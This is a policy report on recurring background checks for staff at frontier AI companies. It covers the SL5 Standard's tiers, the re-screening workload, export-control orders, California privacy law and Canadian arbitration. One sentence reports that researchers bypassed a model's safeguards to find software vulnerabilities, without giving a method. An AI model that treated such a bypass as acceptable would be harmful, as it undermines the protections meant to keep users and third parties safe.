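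The study defines five insight security levels (ISLs), which correspond to the same five kinds of attacker. It mainly recommends compartmentalisation, so that few people know a complete method and each person learns only what their job requires. Controls on insider risk start at ISL3. Protection at ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings and intensive staff vetting, which RAND counts among the major trade-offs for an organisation. As with the earlier levels, RAND describes what each degree of protection would involve but does not tell companies which to choose.

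Vetting matters more for protecting insights than for protecting weights. Limits on file transfers can stop an engineer from copying terabytes of weights, but not from remembering how a training method works. RAND similarly noted in 2024 that a model's architecture, its structure before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many staff need to know it. More people therefore need vetting to protect insights than to protect weights, and technical controls do less to make up for a missed warning sign.

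### The SL5 Standard and its tiers

The most detailed proposal for recurring vetting at AI companies is the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It was produced by the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force started in March 2025 and wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. It consulted widely within the industry and thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others. Their help does not commit either company to the standard.

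Thiergart and colleagues describe an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state. They plan mainly for a company close to automating AI research, because that is when a rival state would have the strongest reasons to steal its models or sabotage its work.

The standard assigns every job one of five Sensitivity Levels, or SenLs. The company reviews these levels every year and whenever a job's duties or access change significantly. In the table, each level's obligations add to those of the level before it.

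| Tier | Vetting | Obligations added at this tier | Re-screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form | Non-disclosure agreement; acceptance of monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | None beyond SenL-1 | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel; acceptance that sensitive operations need two people | Between 13 and 18 months |
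| SenL-5, custody of model weights | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company | Every 13 months |

Thiergart and colleagues call the form a "Private SF-86", after the long questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances fill out. A separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025, gives the detailed definitions, the adjudication criteria and the events that trigger a review.

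Under the SL5 Standard, companies would re-screen staff in the highest tier only about 1.4 times as often as those in the lowest, so the tiers differ mainly in the depth of the checks and the rules that staff must follow. Under the old US rules, by contrast, agencies reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances three times as often as those with Confidential ones. Even employees with ordinary corporate access would be re-screened under the standard more than three times as often as Top Secret holders used to be.

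The Google and OpenAI cases show that a few months' difference in the vetting cycle can affect whether a check comes before, during or after the conduct at issue. Counting from Linwei Ding's first day at Google, a 13-month cycle would have produced a check on 13 August 2022, twelve weeks after he first uploaded confidential files. An 18-month cycle would have produced one eight days before that upload and the next on 13 November 2023, more than six months after the main series of uploads had ended. At OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan would have been checked in August 2026 on a 13-month cycle, shortly before the alleged recordings in September, and in January 2027 on an 18-month cycle, after his arrest.

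Those comparisons depend heavily on chance. Even with perfect checks, the average delay would be 6.5 months on the shorter cycle and 9 months on the longer one.

The company would re-screen people before their scheduled review if they move to a job in a higher tier or if their behaviour sets off an alert in its monitoring. A transfer within the same tier would not trigger a new check. Employees would also sign their access agreements again at least once a year, which would remind them what they must report.

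New staff may start work before their vetting is complete, provided the company limits the risk in other ways. Competitors can hire a researcher within weeks, so a company that waited for every interview would probably lose candidates. Until vetting is complete, however, the employees the company knows least have some access, and protection depends on how tightly the company restricts them.

The standard adds physical and technical controls for cases that vetting misses. Two authorised people must always be present in the most sensitive areas, and anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort there. Sensitive operations on model weights need the approval of two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider this particularly important because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries. A custodian recruited by a foreign state would still have to deceive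 or recruit a colleague before acting.

### With or without the government

Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they do not claim that the tiers are good enough. One of the draft's three main open questions is whether private vetting can ever suffice against the most capable states.

Unlike a government, a company cannot search intelligence files for an employee's foreign contacts or threaten prosecution for a lie on its vetting form. An employee who lies risks dismissal, which may not deter someone who already plans to leave with the company's files.

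The SL5 Task Force revised the standard in *Personnel Screening* in June 2026 without changing the version number. The standard now offers two routes. In the first, a company partners with the government, whose investigators and adjudicators vet the staff. The task force expects this route to give the strongest assurance, but it requires a willing government and possibly new legislation. In the second, the company runs the SenL system itself, though the task force says information from the government would help greatly.

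The choice of route also changes how often people are checked. The intervals of 13 to 18 months apply only to the company-run route, while a partnership would follow the government's reinvestigation rules. For contractors' cleared staff, DCSA now relies on automated searches and a new questionnaire every five years. A weight custodian vetted by the government might therefore complete a questionnaire far less often than one vetted by the company.

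It is hard to say which arrangement would find more warning signs. The government's searches would reveal an arrest or a suspicious bank transaction sooner, but a yearly interview might reveal resentment, an outside offer or a troubling approach that no database records. A company with government support would therefore have good reason to keep its own interviews.

The government route would also be slow to start. The task force wants companies to be able to activate full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to do so, but a company that waited until then to seek clearances would have to join DCSA's long queue of investigations. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that, if nothing changes, AI companies will probably not reach SL5 before they automate much of their research. Companies therefore have a reason to vet the likely custodians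 early, even if the other protections come later.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to speed this up. It lists personnel security as one of five needs, alongside hardware, software, facilities and support that covers all of them. As in the SL5 Standard, the aim is to give companies and the government the option of the highest protection if it becomes strategically important.

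Thiergart and colleagues leave two further questions about staff unanswered. The first is how to give non-US citizens and staff in offices abroad a check equivalent to the American one. Some countries' records are closed to foreign employers, and others may be controlled by the government the company fears. The second is whether the monitoring would be lawful in states with strict privacy laws, and they name California and Illinois as examples. Many leading AI companies are headquartered in California, so this question affects much of the workforce the standard is meant for.

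### The work of re-screening 1,000 people

The intervals determine how much work a programme creates. Take a company with 1,000 staff, of whom 900 are on the 18-month cycle and 100 on the 13-month cycle:

900 × 12/18 = 600 re-checks a year

100 × 12/13 ≈ 92 re-checks a year

The total is about 692 a year, or 13 a week. A five-year cycle for everyone would need 200 a year. The proposed schedule creates about three and a half times as much work, not counting initial screenings, changes of role and alerts.

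If each re-check took a reviewer a day and a half, 692 re-checks would occupy nearly five full-time reviewers, compared with about one and a half on the five-year cycle. The day and a half is an assumption. An automated search for a SenL-1 employee may take minutes, while interviews with a weight custodian and several referees could take days.

False alarms would rise in the same proportion. If 2% of re-checks wrongly flag an employee, about 14 people a year would have to explain themselves, compared with four on the five-year cycle.

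Most of the checks are on the people with the least access. Re-screening the 100 custodians every 13 months instead of every 18 adds only about 26 checks a year. If the company also re-screened everyone else every five years, the total would fall from 692 checks a year to 272.

| Schedule | Re-checks of 900 staff | Re-checks of 100 custodians | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone every five years | 180 | 20 | 200 |
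| Custodians every 13 months, others every five years | 180 | 92 | 272 |
| Everyone every 18 months | 600 | 67 | 667 |
| Custodians every 13 months, others every 18 months | 600 | 92 | 692 |

With a limited budget, thorough checks of the custodians and prompt follow-up of alerts are likely to be worth more than frequent checks of everyone. The case for checking the larger group often is that an attacker can use an ordinary employee's account to reach more sensitive systems, as RAND points out, and that people accumulate access as they change roles. But a company can address much of that by reviewing accounts and permissions.

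### What security experts recommended in 2026

Calls for repeated checks also come from outside the SL5 Task Force. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) includes a proposal to adapt government background checks for staff with access to sensitive AI systems. The agenda draws on consultations with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society about what the field should prioritize.

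According to Gekker and colleagues, ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, much less than a government investigation covers. They suggest that the government could either extend its clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs or run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a formal clearance.

They recommend that companies update checks periodically, or when an employee's access to sensitive information changes significantly, to notice changes in finances, travel or behaviour. They don't specify how often the periodic updates should happen. Their condition for an event-driven review is broader than the SL5 Standard's, because it would cover an employee who gained important new access without moving up a tier.

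Two examples support the case for repeated checks. North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, and Ding took trade secrets from Google. The Ding case is the better argument. The North Korean cases mainly show a failure of initial screening, although a later in-person identity check could expose an impostor who had passed it.

The experts did not rank background checks among the ten most important priorities. Fourteen people at a workshop rated the importance of each candidate project, and seven others estimated the effort it would take. The researchers then counted existing work on each project and calculated:

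cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

By this measure background checks originally came eleventh. They entered the published list in tenth place after the researchers merged some overlapping topics.

The researchers converted importance ratings from one to five into a scale on which a five counts as 100, a four as 10 and a one as −10. Background checks averaged 24.2, compared with 46.9 for the highest-rated project, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. These averages need some care because only ten people voted, so a single five would add ten points. The experts also disagreed more about background checks than about most projects. The standard deviation of their original ratings was 1.13, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects.

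The participants rated government support for background checks and were not asked to rate repeated checks separately. It was the specialists who later wrote that part of the agenda who recommended re-vetting. The ranking is therefore modest evidence that some experts see better vetting as good value, but it doesn't show how often companies should vet staff.

Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research, make a company less attractive to talented people and create "single points of failure". A company with only three cleared custodians, for instance, may have to stop work if one is ill and another is under review. The two-person rule in the SL5 Standard would make such a shortage more likely.

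They give no estimate of how many researchers would leave or decline a job. Experience at pathogen laboratories suggests that the worry is reasonable, but researchers there faced new inspections and inventories at the same time as the checks. An AI company could learn more by introducing the checks in one group first, then comparing its resignations, refused offers and project delays with those in similar groups that don't yet have them.

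### What the rules require

Two sets of rules already touch on insiders at AI companies. One is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to set a security goal that covers insider threats.

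The code's listed measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights or the systems that control that access. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. The code sets no interval for repeating the checks, so a signatory could check a researcher once at hiring and never again. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

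California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

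SB 53 requires large developers to consider insiders, but it does not mention background checks, before or after hiring. A developer can comply by describing only access controls and monitoring, and may leave out details to protect trade secrets or its own security. However, a promise in its framework to re-screen staff every year would be enforceable, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep such promises vague.

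### What AI companies have published

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would restrict unreleased model weights to people who needed access and set up strong programmes to detect insider threats. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, also recommends such programmes in its *Issue Brief* on basic security practices, because firms' own personnel can endanger the security of advanced AI.

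An insider threat programme may consist only of monitoring software and a team that investigates its alerts, without repeat vetting of staff.

In their 2025 safety frameworks, the companies describe the attackers they plan for more clearly than their checks on staff. Google DeepMind tied its security recommendations to RAND's levels, rising to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. At that level RAND recommends an advanced insider threat programme and occasional integrity tests, so the framework implies such measures but doesn't commit Google to a particular schedule of checks.

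Anthropic was unusually explicit in May 2025 that the security standard for its most capable models at the time did not cover threats from employees with lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or from insiders whom a state had compromised. Thiergart and colleagues propose their highest tier for much the same people.

xAI's framework of August 2025 aimed to prevent theft by a motivated attacker who was not a state. Meta's framework of the same year promised to restrict a model with critical risks to a small number of experts, along with protections against hacking and theft. Neither of these commitments includes a promise to check the people with access again.

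The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage.

Microsoft provides the clearest example of recurring vetting by a company that also develops AI. According to its Azure documentation, Microsoft re-screens staff who operate the cloud service every two years. The screening includes a check of criminal records and of US government lists of people subject to sanctions or export restrictions. It covers cloud operations and is much narrower than the SL5 proposal, with no interviews or questions about foreign contacts. Still, it shows that a large technology company can re-screen staff on a fixed cycle and disclose the practice publicly.

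*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the protection of companies' internal models, puts the overall security of the leading AI companies at roughly RAND's SL3. That would mean they have some defence against ordinary insiders but not against an employee working with a capable foreign state. Outsiders can do little to test this estimate because companies keep most of their security measures confidential. A company may also re-screen staff without saying so, and has good reason not to publish the dates.

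Companies could disclose more without helping an attacker. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report evidence about their staff's possible motives for misusing a model. This would include a summary of pre-hire background checks for high-risk roles and any cases of employees or contractors breaking security rules, whether or not they meant harm. Even excellent vetting cannot remove the risk, according to the paper, and foreign agents are particularly difficult to catch.

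The proposal's item on vetting covers only checks before hiring, so a company could report in full without saying whether it ever checked employees again. The proposal also treats a low number of flagged individuals as reassuring when vetting is thorough, but a low number could equally mean that the checks are poor at finding problems. Figures on how many people a company had re-screened, how many checks were overdue and how many employees had lost access would help readers judge the vetting without revealing who was checked or when.

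## Foreign staff and California privacy law at US AI companies

Many of the researchers who build advanced AI in the United States are foreign nationals, and most of the leading companies are based in California. A company that re-checks these researchers has to comply with federal export controls, anti-discrimination laws and California's rules on background reports. In June 2026 the federal government offered to help AI companies vet their staff. A week later it ordered Anthropic to deny its foreign employees access to its two newest models, no matter how well it had vetted them.

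### An offer of help and an order to Anthropic

President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence, on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help, one of which is "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not define that help further, so it could range from searching intelligence files to advising on a questionnaire, and agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anyone. Participation is voluntary for companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

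Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for every customer.

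The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order was unrelated to the conduct of Anthropic's staff.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. His letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), kept the requirement for Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees for 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

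The 120-day period for the vetting partnerships ended on 3 October. NSPM-11 does not require agencies to announce the partnerships or name the companies, so help with vetting could begin without the public knowing. Other agreements between the government and the companies have focused on the models. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government early access to models, information about safeguards, joint research and work on a common industry standard. Six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its main commitments as model monitoring, audits and outside evaluations.

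Companies have meanwhile expanded their own efforts. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, which could mean one check or many. In its stock market filing, the company warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which initial screening cannot detect.

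### When sharing technology with a colleague is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. Under these rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The company normally needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. For example, an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

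US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign persons. Mint notes that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, is a lawful permanent resident, so an order like the one Anthropic received would not have applied to him.

Lawyers disagree about whether using an AI model amounts to receiving technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because a user sees only the model's answers. The Bureau has said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Its rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it. However, giving model weights to employees who work directly with them probably does count as a release.

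A model's answers can also be controlled technology. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of a pre-launch test of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. If the model gives a good answer, the tester may receive information that the company cannot legally share with them. The company cannot always know this in advance, because the information doesn't exist until the model produces it.

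The June letter went further than any of this. It was the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and it contradicted three of the department's own published opinions on remote access to software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asked whether the department had followed the required interagency process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, later told a House committee that there was no interagency review and the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Because the government withdrew the letter, a company still cannot be sure whether its foreign staff will need licences to use its next model.

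Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have for decades used technology control plans to handle the ordinary deemed-export rule. These are written procedures that set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Bureau looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. For AI companies, Just Security recommends adding a log of employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, since a record of opened files would not capture information that a model generated on request.

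The separate International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology. Section 126.18 contains the most useful test for recurring vetting. It applies to foreign companies that the US government has approved to receive American defence technology and that employ people from third countries. Nationality alone does not bar an employee. The company may rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with listed countries such as China, Russia and Iran. These include regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

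Section 126.18 does not permit an American AI company to share military technology with its foreign staff, but the company can use the section's test in its own vetting. Every factor in the test can change after hiring, so a company that adopted it would have good reason to repeat it.

### Vetting by access or by nationality

The proposal in Just Security combines a technology control plan with vetting that depends on what an employee can reach.

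| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Check of immigration status and of government lists of restricted people |
| Use of unreleased models; tests for weapons or hacking abilities | Review of substantive contacts |
| Ability to move model weights or disable a model's safeguards | More rigorous checks, which for the most sensitive jobs would include a detailed questionnaire, the federal adjudicative guidelines and continuous vetting |

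This resembles the SenL tiers of the SL5 Standard, although it sets no intervals for repeating the checks. Companies would still need licences. Each application covers one employee, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. The government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals for military technology, so a company might have to exclude them from some weapons tests altogether.

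The main argument for this approach is that American companies depend on foreign researchers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023, according to Just Security. Many are now citizens or permanent residents, so the share who count as foreign persons is smaller. China recruits the same people, and a researcher who loses access in California may take their experience to China.

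Others want to restrict foreign nationals as a group. Administration officials suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, calls foreign nationals' access to sensitive information at AI companies a national security threat. Mint reports her as saying that a spy can learn a lot without stealing a model, such as who a company's partners are.

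The better argument for such a restriction is that foreign staff can be coerced. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, told senators that Chinese citizens face imprisonment if they refuse to cooperate with their government's requests, and that the government also applies pressure through families and exit bans. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies counter economic espionage. An honest employee could pass every check and then receive a threat against a parent the following week. Nationality is also easy to verify, unlike loyalty.

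Lyons wants laws aimed at the Chinese party-state and does not propose a ban. He describes Chinese nationals as often the party-state's first victims, and would give a researcher under pressure a way to report it and receive protection. A company could include the same reporting channel and protection in its re-screening, since an employee who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat has a strong reason to hide it.

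A rough calculation can compare excluding foreign staff with checking everyone. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers are foreign nationals and one in 1,000 of them is an insider, ten times the rate among the other 700. On average, that makes 0.3 insiders among the foreign staff and 0.07 among the rest. Excluding all 300 would remove about 81% of the expected insiders, but it would also shut out nearly 300 honest people. A check of everyone that caught half of all insiders and wrongly flagged 2% of honest staff would remove 50% and put about 20 honest people under review.

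The tenfold difference is an assumption that no published figures support or refute. If the two rates were equal, excluding the foreign staff would remove only 30% of the expected insiders. Someone who believes that a single theft could be catastrophic might still accept the exclusion, but would have to weigh the harm of losing almost a third of the researchers.

### What discrimination law allows

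A company is not free to make that choice on its own. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, which includes ancestry. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII does not forbid a rule based purely on citizenship, but added that such a rule is unlawful if the employer uses it to exclude people of a particular origin.

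The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from discriminating based on citizenship status when they hire or dismiss citizens, recent permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. People on temporary work visas do not have this protection, though Title VII still covers them. Some courts have also read section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, as forbidding private employers from discriminating against non-citizens.

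Employers may treat people differently based on citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Anthropic could cut off its foreign employees in June because the Commerce Department had ordered it to. A company that barred all Chinese nationals as a precaution would not have that defence.

Companies have been penalized for applying export rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that it had demanded foreign passports from newly hired permanent residents as part of its export checks. Permanent residents are not foreign persons under the export rules, so the company did not need to treat them differently from citizens.

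Title VII has a national security exception for jobs that are subject to a federal security programme under a statute or executive order. An AI company's private vetting programme would not qualify. A voluntary partnership under NSPM-11 probably would not either, unless the government later made clearance a formal requirement for the job.

The safest design for recurring vetting is to ask everyone in a tier the same questions. A company may ask all its custodians of model weights about relatives, travel and business interests abroad, and follow up on answers that suggest pressure. If it asked only the custodians with Chinese surnames, it would discriminate by national origin, and it would miss an American citizen who had a secret contract with a foreign company.

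### Consent and disclosure in California

The rules for checking staff depend largely on who does the checking. Both the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and California's stricter Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) apply to reports from outside agencies. ICRAA covers almost any outside report on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, even if the agency interviewed no one. In *Connor v. First Student* (2018), the California Supreme Court applied it to school bus drivers' background checks, which included criminal records.

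| | FCRA | ICRAA |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A stand-alone document telling the employee that the employer may obtain a report | A stand-alone document that also names the agency and gives the purpose, nature and scope of the investigation |
| Permission | In writing; may cover later checks if it clearly says so | In writing; the law does not clearly allow one form to cover later checks |
| Copy of the report | Before the employer takes adverse action | Within three business days of the employer receiving it, if the employee ticked a box asking for one |
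| Suspected misconduct | No advance notice or permission; a summary after adverse action | No advance notice, permission or copy from the employer |
| Damages without proof of loss | $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation | $10,000, except in class actions |

An employer cannot combine the federal and state notices. In *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019), a federal appeals court held that adding state disclosures to the federal form violated the stand-alone rule.

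Under federal law, one signature can cover years of recurring checks, at least for reports without interviews. California's ICRAA requires the notice to describe the investigation the employer is requesting, and a form signed five years ago is unlikely to describe this year's investigation. Cautious employers in California therefore issue new forms before every check. Continuous vetting through an outside agency is awkward under this rule because the employer would be relying on an old form each time the agency sent an alert.

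The signature is also only partly voluntary. The federal Act does not stop an employer from dismissing or reassigning someone who refuses to sign.

California limits what the report may contain and how the company may use it:

- An outside agency may not report convictions more than seven years old, or arrests that did not lead to a conviction unless the case is still pending.
- Employers may not seek or use records of arrests that ended without a conviction, though they may ask about an arrest for which the person is awaiting trial.
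- Employers may use credit reports only for certain jobs. One category is jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover custody of model weights.
- Before rejecting someone over a conviction, the employer must consider how serious it was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. State regulations extend this duty to existing employees when a new company policy leads to a review of their criminal history.

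The last rule matters to any company that introduces recurring vetting, because the programme would itself be a new policy.

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees since 2023 and applies to the company's own vetting files, such as questionnaires and interview notes. The company must tell staff what it collects and why. Employees can ask the company to show them the data, correct it or delete it, although the company may keep what it needs for security. The Act classifies citizenship and immigration status as sensitive information. The state constitution's right to privacy also applies to private employers, and courts weigh how serious the intrusion is against the employer's reasons for it.

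### One annual re-check, step by step

In this example, a research engineer in California has access to model weights, and the employer uses an outside agency to re-check everyone at that access level once a year. The timetable is invented and is given in business days.

1. **Day 1.** The company sends the federal notice, the ICRAA notice and a third notice that it will use a credit report because the job involves trade secrets. The engineer signs the permission and ticks the box for a copy.
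2. **Day 10.** The agency delivers its report, which lists a fraud conviction from the previous year and a large new debt. It leaves out an arrest from 2024 because the court dismissed the charge.
3. **Day 11.** The company suspends the engineer's access to the weights on full pay. Neither Act expressly says whether a short suspension counts as adverse action, so continuing the pay reduces the legal risk.
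4. **Day 12.** The company sends the engineer the report, a summary of their federal rights and a notice that it may withdraw access permanently because of the conviction. The engineer has at least five business days to reply.
5. **Day 15.** The engineer replies that the conviction belongs to someone else with the same name and that they are getting the court file. This extends the time to reply by another five business days, to day 22.
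6. **Day 18.** The court file shows a different date of birth. The agency corrects its report, and the company restores access.

The debt is real, but the company still has to decide whether it matters. The engineer explains that it came from a parent's medical treatment, and the company accepts this.

If the conviction had been the engineer's, the company could not have made a final decision before day 23. An insider could copy model weights in far less time, so the suspension protects the company more than a quick final decision would. The engineer also lost a week's access because of someone else's crime, and could end the suspension quickly only because they had seen the report.

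### Whether the employee should see the report

Lyons argues that these rules prevent companies from looking for foreign influence at all, because a counter-intelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A spy who read one would learn what the company knows and what it has missed. Lyons wants Congress to override ICRAA and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. Just Security proposes a narrower override, limited to certain procedures for defined sensitive jobs.

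Lyons identifies a real problem but overstates it, because ICRAA does not forbid counter-intelligence checks. A company that already suspects an employee of wrongdoing can order an outside report without telling the employee, getting their permission or giving them a copy. Google could have used this exemption when it questioned Linwei Ding about his uploads in December 2023. A company that uses its own investigators also has few duties under ICRAA. It mainly has to give the employee any public records the investigators collect, such as court judgments. The former intelligence officers whom AI companies are hiring could do much of this work in-house.

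The remaining case is the routine outside check of people whom nobody suspects, which is what recurring vetting involves. Overriding ICRAA would only partly allow a company to withhold those reports from its staff, because employees could still ask to see some of the company's own files under the state's privacy law, and the federal Act would still entitle them to a copy of the agency's report before dismissal.

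The first argument for disclosure is that vetting can produce mistakes. A 2013 Federal Trade Commission study found that about one in five people had an error on at least one of their three credit reports. Foreign records are harder to match to the right person because many people share a name and it can be spelled several ways in English. Assessing foreign influence also requires judgement, and a contact that looks suspicious may be an ordinary scientific collaboration.

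Such a judgement can go badly wrong. In 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist and US citizen born in China, for allegedly sending colleagues in China the design of a restricted device. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later, after other scientists explained that the drawings showed a different device. Xi could produce those experts because he knew what the government thought it had found. An engineer who loses access because of a secret assessment would not know what evidence to challenge.

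Secrecy would also make bias harder to detect. If assessors treat a phone call to Shanghai as more alarming than one to London, the affected employees can notice the pattern by comparing their reports, but only if they receive them.

Vetting could also harm employees who criticize management. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that OpenAI staff complained about weak security to the company's leaders and board. An assessor looking for disgruntled employees, whom NIST associates with some insider crimes, might well list the same people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of OpenAI's internal critics, has said that a security memo he sent to the board was a major reason for his dismissal in 2024. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to it. California law protects employees who report legal violations, and since January 2026 it has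 specifically protected some AI staff who report catastrophic risks. An employee who never sees the assessment will find it harder to show that the company used vetting to get around these laws.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access. That would protect intelligence sources and reduce the conflict with state law, but an employee might then lose their job for reasons that even the employer does not know. NSPM-11 creates no rights enforceable in court and provides for no appeal, whereas people with government clearances have a review procedure.

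The Fair Credit Reporting Act already lets the head of a federal agency delay giving an employee a background report if disclosure would seriously jeopardise a national security investigation. The agency must hand over the report when the investigation ends, with any classified parts removed. A similar rule for sensitive jobs at AI companies would answer most of Lyons's objection, provided someone outside the company had to approve each delay and set its end date.

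## Canada: unions and repeated police checks

In Canada, the main dispute is whether an employer may repeat a check at all. Unions have persuaded arbitrators that an employer needs a better reason to check serving staff than to check applicants. The leading case concerns firefighters in Ottawa. The federal government makes clearance a condition of employment for its own staff, and unions have had little success challenging that system in court.

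### The Ottawa firefighters

In 2007 the City of Ottawa introduced criminal record checks in its fire department, a policy described in *The Abuse of Criminal Record Checks* (Bowal, 2010). Applicants had to let the city obtain their police records before it would hire them. All serving firefighters had to agree to a new check every three years, and also whenever the city had reasonable grounds for one.

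The union challenged only the three-yearly checks. It filed a grievance, a formal complaint that the city had broken the collective agreement, its contract with the union. The city argued that the agreement gave management the right to impose the checks. The union replied that the checks violated firefighters' privacy and that the city should demand one only at hiring or on reasonable grounds, such as a conviction that affected the job, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario court rejects mid-employment criminal record checks*.

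Arbitrator Michel Picher ruled for the union. *Hydro One Inc. and Power Workers' Union* (Stout, 2026), a later award on similar checks, quotes his main reason. An applicant is a stranger to the employer, whereas supervisors have watched an existing employee work and deal with colleagues, often for years. The "extraordinary waiver of privacy" that an employer may ask of a stranger is therefore much harder to justify for existing employees.

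Firefighters enter other people's premises, but Picher did not think this justified a "blanket invasion of privacy", since many tradespeople do the same. He struck down the three-year cycle but left the city free to seek a check when it had reasonable grounds.

His reasoning works better for heavy drinking or a violent temper, which a supervisor may notice, than for an arrest in another city, which a supervisor probably would not. A police check might also miss that arrest. Bowal warns that a check may omit current charges and convictions from other jurisdictions, and that a wrong name or a missing former address can make it useless.

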